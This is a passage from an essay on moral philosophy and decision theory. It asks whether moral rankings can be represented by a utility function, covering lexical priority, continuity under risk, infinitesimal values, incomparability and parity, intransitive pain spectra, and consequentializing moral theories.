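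Lauwers (2010), in *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set*, uses a different argument to reach a similar conclusion, that any impartial and sensitive ranking is either incomplete or has no explicit description.

Zame also claimed that, if we choose two futures at random, an impartial ranking will almost never place one above the other. Greinecker and Nielsen refute this in a correction also called *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*. They slightly change Svensson's argument to obtain a complete, impartial and sensitive ranking that strictly ranks almost all pairs. They confirm Zame's other theorems, so we still cannot describe the ranking explicitly.

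Impartial and sensitive rankings that we can describe leave some pairs of futures unranked. For example, the overtaking criterion adds up the differences in welfare between two futures, one generation at a time. The first future is better if the running total eventually stays above some positive number. If welfare alternates between 1 and 0 across generations in the first future, and between 0 and 1 in the second, the running total goes 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, so neither future is better by this criterion.

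Basu and Mitra's theorem therefore does not show that a moral view we actually hold is too subtle for a utility function. A particularist may have a utility function that nobody can state, but someone who insists on completeness, impartiality and sensitivity for endless futures cannot even state her ranking.

### Deaths and headaches

Strict priority does not always prevent a ranking from having a utility function. Let d be the number of deaths in an outcome and h the number of headaches, and suppose that preventing a death always matters more than preventing any number of headaches. Since d and h are whole numbers, this function represents the ranking:

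u = −d − e × h/(1 + h),

where e is a positive number below 1. Each extra death lowers u by 1. The headaches together lower it by less than e, because h/(1 + h) is always below 1. The table compares this function, with e = 1/2, to one that subtracts a thousandth for every headache.

| Deaths | Headaches | −d − ½ × h/(1 + h) | −d − h/1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −0.25 | −0.001 |
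| 0 | 1,000,000 | −0.4999995 | −1,000 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

In the last column, a million headaches are worse than a death. Changing the thousandth to a billionth would only mean that it takes more than a billion headaches to outweigh a death. A function that counts every headache equally therefore gives the wrong ranking even when we know exactly what will happen.

The function in the third column is still the sum of a contribution from deaths and a contribution from headaches, but each additional headache contributes less than the one before. The first lowers u by 0.25, the second by about 0.08, and the thousandth by almost nothing. As long as we use only the order of the values of u, this doesn't mean that later headaches are less bad. If the numbers measured how bad each headache was, the function would be hard to accept, since the thousandth person may suffer as much as the first.

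In *A Note on Utility Representations of Lexicographic Preferences*, Zheng applies the same idea when the lower value can be any real number. If x is a whole number and y is real, x + arctan(y)/π gives x priority over y, because arctan(y)/π always lies between −1/2 and 1/2.

Shi and colleagues show that a utility function can exist even when the higher value has no smallest step. Suppose the higher value can be any fraction, so that there is always another level between any two. We can list the fractions and give them widths of 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, which add up to 1/2. Each fraction then gets an interval of numbers as long as its width, placed above the intervals of all smaller fractions. We fit the levels of the lower value into each interval by squeezing the real numbers into it in order. An option with more of the higher value then always gets a larger number, and the lower value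 only affects the ranking of options that tie on the higher one.

A lexical ranking has a utility function if and only if every value except possibly the least important has countably many levels. For example, if we rank outcomes by the number of deaths and the intensity of some pain, where intensity can be any real number, the ranking has a utility function when deaths come first, but not when pain comes first and deaths only break ties.

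Only differences that matter morally count as levels. Suppose the intensity of pain can be any real number, but only the intensity rounded down to a whole number matters morally. A utility function can then represent a ranking that gives pain priority over something else.

### Strict priority under risk

When outcomes are uncertain, we might rank prospects by the average value of −d − e × h/(1 + h). A certain headache is then worth −e/2, and a probability p of one death with no headaches is worth −p, so the risk is better whenever p is less than e/2. If e is 1/2, we should then accept a 24% risk of somebody's death to prevent one headache. If e is one in a million, we should still accept a risk of one in four million.

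Choosing a different utility function cannot restore strict priority. Suppose a function assigns a loss of k to a headache and a loss of K to a death. A probability p of death then has an expected loss of pK, which is less than k whenever p is below k/K. So anyone who ranks prospects by expected utility must accept some small risk of death to prevent a headache. Someone who refuses every such risk rejects the continuity axiom of expected utility theory.

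She also cannot represent her ranking by a function that is not an average. Suppose she compares prospects by the expected number of deaths and breaks ties by the expected number of headaches. If probabilities can take any real value from 0 to 1, the expected number of deaths can vary continuously, so Debreu's proof applies and no utility function represents her ranking of prospects, even though one represents her ranking of outcomes that are certain.

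Strict priority is hard to accept under risk. Driving to a pharmacy for aspirin slightly increases the chance that somebody dies in an accident, so strict priority implies that we should leave the headache untreated. With e equal to one in a million, the function ranks the drive as better than the headache if the risk of death is small enough, but it ranks a risk of a millionth or more as worse than any number of headaches. This may look like a reasonable compromise.

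Maximizing the expected value of u has a strange consequence when many people make such choices. Suppose four million people can each prevent a headache at a one-in-four-million risk of death. If everyone else prevents theirs, one more headache would lower u by half a millionth, while the extra risk lowers its expected value by only a quarter of a millionth. Each person should therefore take the risk. But if everyone does, we expect one death, which is far worse on this function than four million headaches. The function counts a headache as much worse when there are no others, and under risk this affects what people should do. So although e × h/(1 + h) gives the right order for outcomes that are certain, its diminishing contributions are hard to defend under risk.

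### Comparing lists of numbers

We can give each outcome a list of numbers, or vector, instead of a single number, and compare the lists entry by entry, in order. An outcome with one death and no headaches gets (−1, 0), and one with no deaths and a million headaches gets (0, −1,000,000). The second is better because its first entry is higher. For leximin, we list people's welfare from lowest to highest.

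This also preserves strict priority under risk if we average each entry separately and then compare the averages in order. A one-in-a-billion chance of a death has an average first entry of −0.000000001, so it ranks below any option whose average first entry is 0, whatever the other entries are. Such rankings can satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence, but they violate continuity.

Rusonik and colleagues develop a social ranking of this sort, which they call "lexitarian". It describes a population by how many people are in each position, such as being adequately fed. The planner first compares the total value of the most basic positions, and considers less basic ones only if these totals are equal. Suppose medicine and adequate food are on the same level, with medicine worth 3 to a person who needs it and adequate food worth 1. Giving ten people medicine then justifies leaving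 twenty others short of food, since the gain is 30 and the loss is 20. But if art classes belong to a lower level, no number of them compensates for one person's loss of adequate food. Unlike leximin, this ranking allows trade-offs between different people within a level, and rules out only trade-offs between levels.

The planner's own ranking determines which positions are comparable. Positions p and q are comparable if enough people in p are at least as good as one person in q, and enough people in q are at least as good as one in p. Rusonik and colleagues prove that a ranking is lexitarian if and only if it satisfies four conditions:

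- It is complete and transitive.
- Adding the same population to two others never changes their order.
- No population is worse than an empty one.
- When all the positions involved are comparable, enough repetitions of any improvement outweigh any other difference.

If we apply the fourth condition to all positions, comparable or not, the ranking becomes utilitarian, and a single sum represents it. Rusonik and colleagues call this an assumption of commensurability. They also admit that the second condition is questionable when a position covers only one aspect of a person's life, because it requires us to ignore inequality in food when we evaluate inequality in self-fulfilment. A list of sums therefore cannot represent the view of an egalitarian who thinks these two kinds of inequality interact.

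A lexitarian ranking may still have a utility function, though that function cannot be a sum. Each population is finite, so if there are only countably many positions, there are only countably many populations, and we can assign them utilities one at a time. But if positions include every real level of health, we can compare one person at each level with and without an art class, and Debreu's proof shows that no utility function exists.

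Lists have no common scale. On the lexitarian view, we can double all the numbers for art without changing any comparison, because we never weigh them against the numbers for food. So we cannot say how much better one outcome is than another when they differ in both respects. Rusonik and colleagues extend their theorem to time and uncertainty, but their axioms oddly allow the planner to use different probabilities and different discount rates for needs at different levels. They note that stronger axioms would rule this out.

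### Infinitely small numbers

We can keep a single value for each outcome if we allow infinitesimals. A positive infinitesimal ε is greater than 0 but smaller than 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and every other positive real number. Rizza (2015), in *Nonstandard utilities for lexicographically decomposable orderings*, shows that if x has lexical priority over y, we can represent the ranking by

u = x + εy.

If two outcomes differ in x, the difference is a positive real number, and no real multiple of ε is large enough to cancel it. If they have the same x, the outcome with the higher y ranks higher. For three values in order of priority, the function is x + εy + ε²z.

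If we allow infinitesimal values, the value of an outcome with d deaths and h headaches can be −d − εh, where ε is a positive infinitesimal. Every headache makes the same contribution, yet a billion headaches are less bad than one death, or than any positive real probability of one, however small. So we can give deaths strict priority and still add values, if we give up the rule that enough repetitions of a small quantity exceed any larger one.

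In one number system that Rizza considers, developed by James Henle, we can think of an infinitesimal as the sequence 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. One sequence is greater than another if it is greater from some point onwards. The value of a death is then −1, −1, −1 and so on, while the value of a million headaches is −1,000,000, −500,000, −333,333⅓ and so on. After the millionth place, the headaches are less bad. In effect, we keep reducing the weight of a headache and look at the order that eventually results.

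This system has drawbacks as a general theory of numbers. The sequences 1, 0, 1, 0, ... and 0, 1, 0, 1, ... are not equal, but neither is greater than the other. Their product is zero although neither of them is. Rizza's other construction keeps the ordinary laws of arithmetic and the complete ordering, but it relies on the axiom of choice. Neither problem is serious for values such as x + εy, since we can always compare two of them by comparing x first and then y. But we compare lists (x, y) in the same way, so the infinitesimal adds little beyond convenient notation.

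Rizza emphasises that uncountably many functions are equally good, because any positive infinitesimal can replace ε. For example, 2ε and ε² give the same ranking. So although −d − εh appears to set an exchange rate between deaths and headaches, the ranking does not determine that rate.

According to a theorem by Skala that Rizza cites, every complete and transitive ranking has a utility function in some number system of this kind, including the impartial and sensitive rankings of infinite futures. But for these rankings we can't explicitly describe both the number system and the function, because that would give us an explicit description of the ranking, which Zame and Lauwers rule out.

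### Is continuity a moral claim?

Continuity can look like a technicality, and Debreu's proof may seem to concern only the real numbers, not ethics. Nobody ever compares more than finitely many outcomes, and every complete and transitive ranking of finitely many outcomes has a utility function. If we measured welfare in hundredths of a unit, leximin for two people would have one too.

But continuity has moral consequences when values come in every real degree. Suppose (4, 5) is better than (4, 4). If the ranking is continuous, then (4 − t, 5) must also be better than (4, 4) for some small positive t, so a gain of 1 to one person can outweigh some loss to the person who ends up worst off. Under leximin, no gain to the other person can outweigh such a loss, however small. Anyone who assumes continuity, even just for mathematical convenience, therefore rules out leximin.

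A utility function need not be continuous, but Debreu's argument shows that even the weaker countability condition has moral consequences. In the example of suffering and beauty, suppose that more beauty is always better when suffering is the same. Call a level of freedom from suffering protected if, starting from that level, raising beauty from 1 to 2 never makes up for any increase in suffering, however small. If a utility function exists, then at each protected level the utilities of beauty 1 and beauty 2 are the endpoints of an interval. These intervals cannot overlap, so only countably many levels are protected. At every other level, raising beauty from 1 to 2 makes up for some increase in suffering.

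On a continuous domain, then, anyone who accepts a utility function must allow trade-offs at almost every level. One good reason to allow them is that if suffering can vary by any real amount, two policies will hardly ever cause exactly the same amount, so a value that only breaks ties will hardly ever affect a decision. Somebody who thinks that beauty matters probably wants it to matter more often than that. She can reply that tiny differences in suffering are morally insignificant, but then she needs to say where significant differences begin. If she ignores every difference below a certain size, "equally good" may not be transitive, because many insignificant differences can add up to a significant one. If she rounds suffering to whole units instead, she has a utility function, but a tiny change across a boundary takes priority over any amount of beauty.

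When outcomes are certain and deaths and headaches come in whole numbers, continuity has no moral content, because outcomes cannot differ by less than one death or one headache. But the probability of a death can be as small as we like, so continuity for risky prospects implies that some risk of death is small enough to be worth accepting to prevent a headache.

So whether a ranking has a utility function is an imperfect guide to whether it allows trade-offs. Two people may agree that no benefit to others can make up for even a small loss to the poorest person, but one may think welfare comes in steps of one hundredth while the other thinks it can take any real value. Only the first person's ranking has a utility function, although both would give the same answer about the 10 grams of rice.

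## What if some values cannot be compared, or betterness runs in circles?

Leximin and the other lexical rankings order every pair of outcomes. They lack a utility function only when they have too many levels of value. If a ranking leaves some pairs unordered, or betterness can run in a circle, three outcomes are enough to rule out a utility function.

### The small-improvement argument

Joseph Raz imagines someone who could succeed as either a lawyer or a clarinettist. Neither career seems better than the other. They do not seem equally good either, because if they were, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, and it does not seem to be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* traces this kind of argument to the 1950s, when decision theorists applied it to preferences.

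Let A be the legal career, B the musical career, and A+ the legal career with a small improvement. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, states the argument in general form:

1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. So A and B are not equally good, since otherwise A+, being better than A, would also be better than B.

The argument works for moral value too. A could be an outcome in which somebody keeps an important promise, and B one in which she breaks it and makes many people happy. If neither is better, it is hard to believe that making one bystander slightly happier in one outcome would make it better than the other.

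No utility function can represent these judgements. A function that gives A+ a higher number than A must also give B a number, and any number it gives B implies a false comparison. If B's number is higher than A's, then B is ranked better than A, and if it is lower, B is ranked worse. If B's number is the same as A's, then A+ is ranked better than B.

Step 4 assumes transitivity. Someone who believes that any two outcomes are comparable could instead say that A is as good as B and B is as good as A+, although A+ is better than A. Fishburn's project funder had the same pattern of preferences about $950, $955 and $1,080. *The argument from small improvement is a red herring* (2023) objects that the argument therefore gives us no reason to give up completeness unless we already have a reason to prefer transitivity. This is a fair objection to the usual conclusion, but a utility function requires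 both completeness and transitivity, so if the three judgements are true, no utility function can represent them, whichever condition we give up.

The judgements themselves may be false. Perhaps one career is better, or the two are exactly equal, and we can't tell. Chang replies with a case in which such ignorance is implausible. You taste a cup of coffee and a cup of tea and judge that neither tastes better to you, and that a slightly more fragrant tea would not taste better than the coffee either. It would be strange if one did taste better to you and you could never find out.

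She also has a version that does not depend on judging particular cases. The legal career is clearly better than the musical one if the lawyer's salary is high enough, and clearly worse if it is low enough. If a single dollar can never take the legal career from worse to better, then at some salary in between it is neither. The careers cannot be equally good at that salary, because then fifty cents more would make the legal career better and fifty cents less would make it worse, and those two salaries are only a dollar apart. Someone who says we merely don't know which career is better has to accept that a dollar sometimes makes this difference. I don't think that is absurd, but it is much less plausible for careers than for lengths or weights.

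### Several functions instead of one

Suppose the judgements are true. We can still describe the ranking with numbers if we use more than one function. Let the careers have these scores, where the improved legal job is more secure and also leaves some evenings free for music:

| Career | Security | Artistic fulfilment |
|---|---|---|
| A: legal | 3 | 1 |
| A+: improved legal | 4 | 2 |
| B: musical | 1 | 3 |

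We can count one career as at least as good as another exactly when it scores at least as high on both functions. Then, as we wanted, A+ is better than A, while B is neither better nor worse than either of them.

Every transitive ranking in which each outcome is at least as good as itself has a set of functions of this kind, even if the ranking is incomplete. The set contains one function for each outcome z, which gives 1 to every outcome at least as good as z and 0 to the rest. If x is at least as good as y, then by transitivity x scores at least as high as y on every function. If x is not at least as good as y, then y scores 1 and x scores 0 on the function for y.

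This method works even for leximin, which has no single utility function, but it may require as many functions as there are outcomes. Evren and Ok (2011), in *On the multi-utility representation of preference relations*, also consider the case where the functions must be continuous, and still find the requirements "surprisingly weak", except when the set of functions must be finite. Ok (2002), in *Utility representation of an incomplete preference relation*, obtains continuous functions that assign each option a list of numbers, for rankings that are in a certain sense not too incomplete.

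Representing a ranking is harder if the set of functions must be finite. If two functions together represent a complete ranking, they never put two outcomes in opposite orders, so their sum represents the ranking by itself. The same is true of any finite number of functions. Leximin on real-valued welfare is complete and no single function represents it, so no finite set can either.

In 2004, Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved a version of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem without completeness, the assumption that any two uncertain prospects can be compared. Suppose there are finitely many outcomes (the theorem is somewhat more general), and a ranking of prospects is transitive, satisfies independence and is continuous, meaning that "at least as good as" is preserved in limits. Then there is a set of functions such that one prospect is at least as good as another exactly when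 its expected value is at least as high on every function.

With such a set, one prospect can be better than another even though some of the functions give them equal expected values. Evren (2012), in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations*, characterises the rankings for which there is a compact set (roughly, one that is bounded and includes its limits) of continuous functions that all give the better prospect a higher expected value.

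These theorems have a surprising consequence in a case devised by Caspar Hare. Let B+ be an improved musical career with scores of 2 and 4. A coin toss decides which career you get:

| | Heads | Tails | Average scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improved coin | A+ (4, 2) | B+ (2, 4) | (3, 3) |
| Plain coin | B (1, 3) | A (3, 1) | (2, 2) |

The improved coin has the higher average on both functions, so it is better. Yet if the coin lands heads, A+ is not better than B, and if it lands tails, B+ is not better than A. Philosophers disagree about whether we should prefer the improved coin. The plain coin gives an even chance of A or B, and the improved coin replaces each with something better, so those who say no must reject independence or deny that only the probabilities of the outcomes matter.

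### One function that goes too far

A single function can also be useful if we ask less of it. Call a function one-way if it gives better outcomes higher numbers and equally good outcomes equal numbers, but may also order outcomes that the ranking leaves unordered. We get one-way functions for the three careers by taking weighted averages of their scores:

| Weight on security | A | A+ | B |
|---|---|---|---|
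| 0.2 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.6 | 3.6 | 1.4 |

Every row correctly ranks A+ above A. But if the small-improvement argument is correct, every row also implies false comparisons with B. With a weight of 0.2, B ranks above both legal careers, and with 0.8 it ranks below both.

Robert Aumann proved in 1962 that, even without the completeness axiom of von Neumann and Morgenstern, there is a one-way function that ranks prospects by expected value, given finitely many outcomes and a suitable continuity condition. Without risk, a one-way function exists whenever a transitive ranking has countably many outcomes. To construct one, we list the outcomes and give them the weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Each outcome's number is the total weight of all the outcomes it is at least as good as, including itself. A better outcome gets a higher number because its total includes everything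 in the worse one's total, plus its own weight.

With uncountably many outcomes, there may be no one-way function. If a ranking is complete, any one-way function for it is also a utility function that represents it. Leximin on real-valued welfare is complete, but no utility function represents it, so it can't have a one-way function.

One-way functions are more useful for making choices than for describing value. Suppose that when neither of two careers is better, we may choose either. Then someone in the improved legal career, A+, may switch to music, B, and later from B to the original legal career, A. Each switch seems permissible, but she ends up in a worse career than she started with. She can avoid this by using the same row of the table for every choice. With a weight of 0.5 she stays with A+, and with 0.2 she switches to B and stays there.

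In later work, Chang suggests that when our reasons don't settle which option to choose, we can commit ourselves to one and so create a reason to stick with it. Someone who follows a one-way function could be making a commitment of this kind. The function's weights would reflect her decision about how to live, and another person could reasonably choose different ones.

### Parity or vagueness?

So far we have assumed that neither A nor B is better and that they are not equally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such options incommensurable. It calls them incomparable only if no positive relation holds between them, and Chang thinks incomparability is a further claim. She believes two things can be "on a par", a fourth way of being comparable alongside better, worse and equally good.

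Chang asks us to suppose that Mozart and Michelangelo are not equally creative, but that neither is more creative than the other. She then imagines a long series of sculptors, each slightly worse than the last in one respect, running from Michelangelo down to a hopeless sculptor named Talentlessi. Mozart is clearly more creative than Talentlessi, so the two are comparable. Chang holds that if two very different artists are comparable, a small change to one of them in one respect cannot make them incomparable. Applying this at each step back up the series, she concludes that Mozart is also comparable with Michelangelo.

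She allows exceptions. Suppose we cannot compare one person's welfare with another's, so that one outcome is better only if somebody is better off and nobody is worse off. Then (10, 9) and (9, 10) are incomparable, but raising the 9 in the second pair to 10 gives (10, 10), which is better than (10, 9). This small difference makes the outcomes comparable because the rule never balances one person's welfare against the other's. The two career scores work the same way, so they fit incomparability better than parity.

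If some outcomes are on a par, no utility function represents betterness, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. A set of functions can represent the fact that neither outcome is at least as good as the other, but not whether they are on a par or incomparable.

Wlodek Rabinowicz distinguishes parity from incomparability by which preferences are permissible. X is better than Y if we are required to prefer it, and they are on a par if we may prefer either. We could call them incomparable if the only permissible attitude is neither to prefer one nor to be indifferent. There are four possible attitudes (preferring X, preferring Y, indifference, and none of these), and at least one must be permissible, which gives 2⁴ − 1 = 15 possible relations. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Incommensurability and Vagueness*, points out that we cannot assign two incommensurable things numbers for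 their positions in the order of value.

Broome (1997), in *Is incommensurability vagueness?*, compares an adventurous career with a series of secure ones that pay more and more. The best-paid secure career is better than the adventurous one, and the worst-paid is worse. In between, there may be a zone in which we cannot say which is better. Raz holds that neither career is better anywhere in this zone, but Broome holds that it is neither true nor false that either is better, just as it may be neither true nor false that a man with thinning hair is bald.

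Broome argues that if Raz is right about the middle of the zone, we would expect its edges to be vague. Near the upper edge, it would be false that the adventurous career is better, but not quite false that the secure one is better. Broome thinks this is impossible because of what he calls the collapsing principle: if it is false that y is better than x, and not false that x is better than y, then x is better than y. So if Raz's zone exists, its edges must be sharp, which Broome finds implausible. He concludes that the whole zone is vague.

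Broome supports the principle with an example about the suburbs of Canberra, which are named after great Australians. Suppose there are two candidates, Exe and Wye, and it is false that Wye is the greater Australian but not false that Exe is. The next suburb should then obviously be named after Exe, and Broome infers that Exe must be greater. I am not convinced. Exe may deserve the suburb because he has some claim to be the greater Australian and Wye has none, and he can have that claim without being greater. Other philosophers have given counterexamples to the principle. Elson's *Incommensurability as Vagueness* defends Broome's conclusion without relying on it.

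Chang objects that we treat hard moral comparisons differently from borderline cases of baldness. If we have to classify a borderline man as bald or not bald, we may toss a coin. But if two people disagree about whether keeping a certain promise is morally better than making many people happy, they can't settle it by tossing a coin, because they really disagree about what matters more. Her objection shows that vagueness about betterness would be unlike vagueness about baldness, but Broome could accept this and explain the difference by the practical importance of betterness.

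The diagnosis affects whether a utility function exists. According to the most widely held theory of vagueness, a statement is true if it is true on every acceptable way of making the vague word precise. Suppose the rows of the table of weights are the acceptable ways of making "better" precise. Each row ranks all three careers and has a utility function, so it is true that some utility function represents betterness, although this is not true of any particular function.

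Broome argues that at least some ways of making "better" precise rank every pair of options, but he cannot rule out that others leave some pairs of options unranked. If all of them are complete and transitive and meet the countability condition, a utility function can still exist, although vagueness leaves us unable to identify the right one. No utility function can exist if some options are on a par or incomparable.

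### A spectrum of pains

In *A Continuum Argument for Intransitivity* (1996), Larry Temkin develops an argument that goes back to Stuart Rachels, the son of the James Rachels who compared killing with letting die. It rests on three claims:

- Whatever pain a person has, it would be worse for her to have a slightly milder pain for twice as long.
- A series of such slight differences connects torture with a very mild ache.
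- Two years of torture are worse than a very mild ache, however long the ache lasts.

Suppose the first pain, P₁, has intensity 100 and lasts two years. Each later pain is one unit less intense and lasts twice as long, so P₂ has intensity 99 and lasts four years. The last, P₁₀₀, has intensity 1 and lasts 2¹⁰⁰ years, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰ years.

P₁ is better than P₂, P₂ is better than P₃, and so on down to P₁₀₀. But P₁₀₀ is better than P₁. A utility function u would therefore have to satisfy

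u(P₁) > u(P₂) > … > u(P₁₀₀) > u(P₁),

which makes u(P₁) greater than itself.

One-way functions do not help, because they have to satisfy the same inequalities. Sets of functions do not help either. If each pain in the series scores at least as high as the next on every function, then P₁ scores at least as high as P₁₀₀ on every function, so P₁₀₀ cannot rank above P₁.

### Breaking the circle

We can avoid the cycle by denying that a slightly milder pain of twice the length is always worse. Suppose the badness of a pain is its intensity multiplied by t/(1 + t), where t is its length in years, so that each extra year matters less than the one before. Badness then rises from about 66.7 at P₁ to about 93.5 at P₆, and falls to about 1 at P₁₀₀. This function correctly ranks the torture as worse than the mild ache, but it makes the next pain less bad at 94 of the 99 steps between them. We can reduce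 the 94 exceptions to one with a function that gives strict priority to avoiding pains above some intensity, such as 50, and otherwise multiplies intensity by length.

Another response is that the mild ache really is worse than the torture. If badness is intensity multiplied by length, the torture has a badness of 200 and the ache about 1.3 × 10³⁰. Nobody can imagine an ache that lasts vastly longer than the universe has existed, so our confidence that it would be better than torture may come from imagining an ordinary lifetime with an ache. This is only a weak reason to distrust the intuition, since many people find the torture worse because they think length doesn't matter when a pain is so mild.

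We could also say that it is vague where the chain breaks. Suppose it is indeterminate whether pains above 30, above 60, or above some level in between have priority over milder ones. Exactly one step fails for each level we might choose, but it is a different step each time, so we cannot call any particular step false. This explains why every step looks acceptable, and it is compatible with a utility function for each precise level.

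The worry about this response is that the steps in Temkin's argument differ from those in the paradox of the heap. We believe that removing one grain cannot turn a heap into a non-heap because one grain seems too little to matter. But we have a positive reason for believing that the longer pain is worse, which is that doubling its length outweighs a slight reduction in intensity. Someone who blames vagueness needs to explain why this reason stops applying somewhere in the middle of the sequence.

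Parfit's Continuum Argument about populations has a similar structure. It starts with people who have excellent lives. At each step, the lives get slightly worse but there are many more people, which seems better overall. By transitivity, an enormous population of people whose lives are barely worth living is better than the first one, a result Parfit calls the Repugnant Conclusion. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, we can block the argument if two neighbouring populations are on a par, because the step between them is then not an improvement.

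One gap is not enough if the first population is also to be better than the last. Suppose the only gap is between populations J and K, where K is the larger. Every step up to J is an improvement, so J is at least as good as the first population. The first is better than the last, and the last is either better than K or K itself. So J is better than K, which means they are not on a par. With two gaps, this argument fails. In the series of pains, a set of two functions produces exactly two gaps if one prioritizes pains above 50 and the other prioritizes pains above 30. The functions rank the two pains on either side of each threshold in opposite orders, but give the same ranking for every other step and for the two ends of the series.

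The parity must also persist however many people we add to the larger population. Otherwise, a still larger one would be better and the argument would succeed. Chang admits that this is unusual. If two careers are on a par, a large enough rise in the salary of one will normally make it better. But she thinks such persistent parity may be plausible in a spectrum of this kind. Parity preserves transitivity but not completeness, so a utility function still cannot represent these values.

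### Value that depends on the comparison

Temkin takes seriously the possibility that all three claims about pain are true and that "better than" is not transitive. His explanation is that different considerations can be relevant to different comparisons. The length of two pains matters a great deal when they are almost equally intense, but little or not at all when one is torture and the other a mild ache.

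We can construct a small cycle from this kind of rule. If two pains differ in intensity by 3 or less, the one with the lower product of intensity and length is better. If they differ by more, the less intense one is better.

| Pain | Intensity | Years | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Y | 7 | 2 | 14 |
| Z | 4 | 5 | 20 |

X is better than Y because 10 is less than 14, and Y is better than Z because 14 is less than 20. But X and Z differ in intensity by 6, so Z is better than X.

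Numbers can describe these comparisons if we attach them to pairs of outcomes. By the relevant measure, X beats Y by 4, Y beats Z by 6, and Z beats X by 6. If these were differences between the values of single outcomes, they would have to add up to zero around the circle, because

(u(X) − u(Y)) + (u(Y) − u(Z)) + (u(Z) − u(X)) = 0.

The three numbers add up to 16. Positive numbers cannot add up to zero on any scale, so we cannot derive the comparisons by assigning a number to each pain.

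In organic unities such as Chisholm's case of the paintings and the music, the parts interact inside each whole, and each whole keeps its value whatever we compare it with. Two similar paintings are worth 9 whether the alternative is a painting with music or nothing at all. On Temkin's view, by contrast, X has no such fixed value, because how much its intensity and length count depends on the alternative. We could distinguish X-compared-with-Y from X-compared-with-Z and give each its own number, but, as with options that include their whole context, the numbers would add no information to the original comparisons.

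A cycle also makes choosing harder than incomparability does. Someone who cannot compare the law with music can at least choose a career that is not worse than any other. But if the only options are X, Y and Z, and they form a cycle, each is worse than another. A person facing Z would have reason to pay a little to exchange it for Y, then Y for X, and then X for Z. She would end up where she began, with less money. Each exchange seems like an improvement, and she cannot use a one-way function to decide where to stop.

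Broome holds that comparatives such as "better than" are transitive as a matter of logic. If he is right, betterness cannot run in a circle, and at least one of Temkin's three claims is false. Temkin can reply that "taller than" is transitive because each person has a height regardless of whom we compare her with, and that we may not assume the same about value. The word "better" alone cannot settle this, but I think the analogy with other comparatives puts the burden of proof on Temkin. All three claims about pain are plausible, but the claim about the mild ache concerns lengths of time that we cannot imagine, and the claim that a slightly milder pain of twice the length is worse must hold at all 99 steps.

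## Do the arguments that ethics cannot be a utility function show that none exists?

People who say that ethics cannot be a utility function often have in mind one of the views we have discussed. We can find out what their argument establishes by asking six questions about it, in this order:

1. Does it deny that there is a single ranking of outcomes, perhaps because the ranking varies with the person or with the available alternatives?
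2. Does it deny completeness, by leaving two outcomes unranked?
3. Does it deny transitivity?
4. Does it deny the countability condition?
5. Does it deny the expectational form, that is, the claim that we can rank prospects by the average value of their outcomes?
6. Does it deny only that value is a sum?

If the answer to any of the first four questions is yes and the argument is sound, no single utility function represents the view. If the view fails only the expectational form, additivity, or both, a utility function still represents it.

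| View | First demand it fails | Utility function for outcomes? |
|---|---|---|
| Not taking the biggest piece of cake | A single ranking | Not for pieces of cake, but yes if outcomes include politeness |
| Careers on a par, or incomparable | Completeness | No |
| Temkin's three claims about pain | Transitivity | No |
| Leximin, when welfare can take any real value | Countability condition | No |
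| Impartial and sensitive rankings of endless futures | Countability condition | No |
| Preventing deaths before headaches, in whole numbers | Expectational form | Yes |
| Tossing a coin for the kidney | Expectational form | Yes |
| Organic unities, holism of reasons, comparative desert, rank-weighted equality | Additivity | Yes |

Some arguments are too vague to test until we know what the speaker means. Someone who says that we cannot put a number on friendship may mean that a friendship is neither better nor worse than a successful career, nor exactly as good, which denies completeness. She may mean that no number of small pleasures outweighs a friendship, which is compatible with a utility function if friendships and pleasures come in whole numbers. Or she may mean that the value of a friendship depends on the rest of a person's life, which denies only additivity.

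We also have to settle what counts as an outcome, because a fuller description can remove a failure, as it does in the cake and kidney examples. If a critic leaves something morally important out of the outcomes and then finds that no function fits, they have shown only that their description was incomplete.

### From right acts to a ranking

Many moral theories specify which acts are right without referring to the value of outcomes. Philosophers "consequentialize" such a theory by looking for a ranking of outcomes on which the acts it permits are exactly the acts with the best outcomes. James Dreier's recipe is to count whatever features of an act are relevant under the theory as part of the act's consequences. If the theory forbids breaking promises, for example, a broken promise counts as a bad consequence.

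Douglas Portmore finds it compelling that it is always permissible to bring about the best outcome, but he does not want to accept utilitarian conclusions about killing innocent people. He hopes to keep the idea and avoid the conclusions by changing how outcomes are ranked. Martin Peterson has made the stronger claim that every moral theory has a utility function that can represent it, and the forum post *(Almost) every moral theory can be represented by a utility function* uses his work to argue for consequentialism.

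The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* uses an example with three people, Abe, Bert and Carl, to illustrate the main difficulty. Most people think Abe should not break a promise even to prevent Bert and Carl from breaking theirs. But if broken promises are bad, two are presumably worse than one. Consequentializers therefore usually let each person have his own ranking of outcomes. Suppose each person's utility function subtracts 10 for each promise he breaks and 1 for each promise somebody else breaks. If only Abe breaks his promise, the outcome is worth −10 on Abe's function and −1 on Bert's. If Bert and Carl break theirs and Abe does not, it is worth −2 on Abe's function and −11 on Bert's. Abe's function ranks the second outcome higher and Bert's ranks the first higher, so each of them has a utility function but they don't share one.

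A commenter on the forum post points out that the problem can also arise within one life. If lying is always wrong, I must not lie today even to avoid telling two lies tomorrow. A function that subtracts the same amount for every lie would rank lying today higher. A function that gives an equally terrible value to every history containing a lie would rank the two options equally. To rank not lying today higher, I need a function that gives extra weight to today's lies, and tomorrow I need a different function that gives extra weight to that day's lies.

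### Brown's theorem

We can say exactly which theories have a single ranking. Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, considers theories that specify which choices are right for every agent and every finite set of possible worlds she might choose between. Following Moore, he ranks whole worlds rather than adding up the goodness of their parts, so organic unities are no obstacle to consequentializing a theory.

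He proves that the right choices are always the best ones according to exactly one complete and transitive ranking if and only if the theory meets three conditions:

- Agent neutrality: if two people face the same alternatives, the same choices are right for both.
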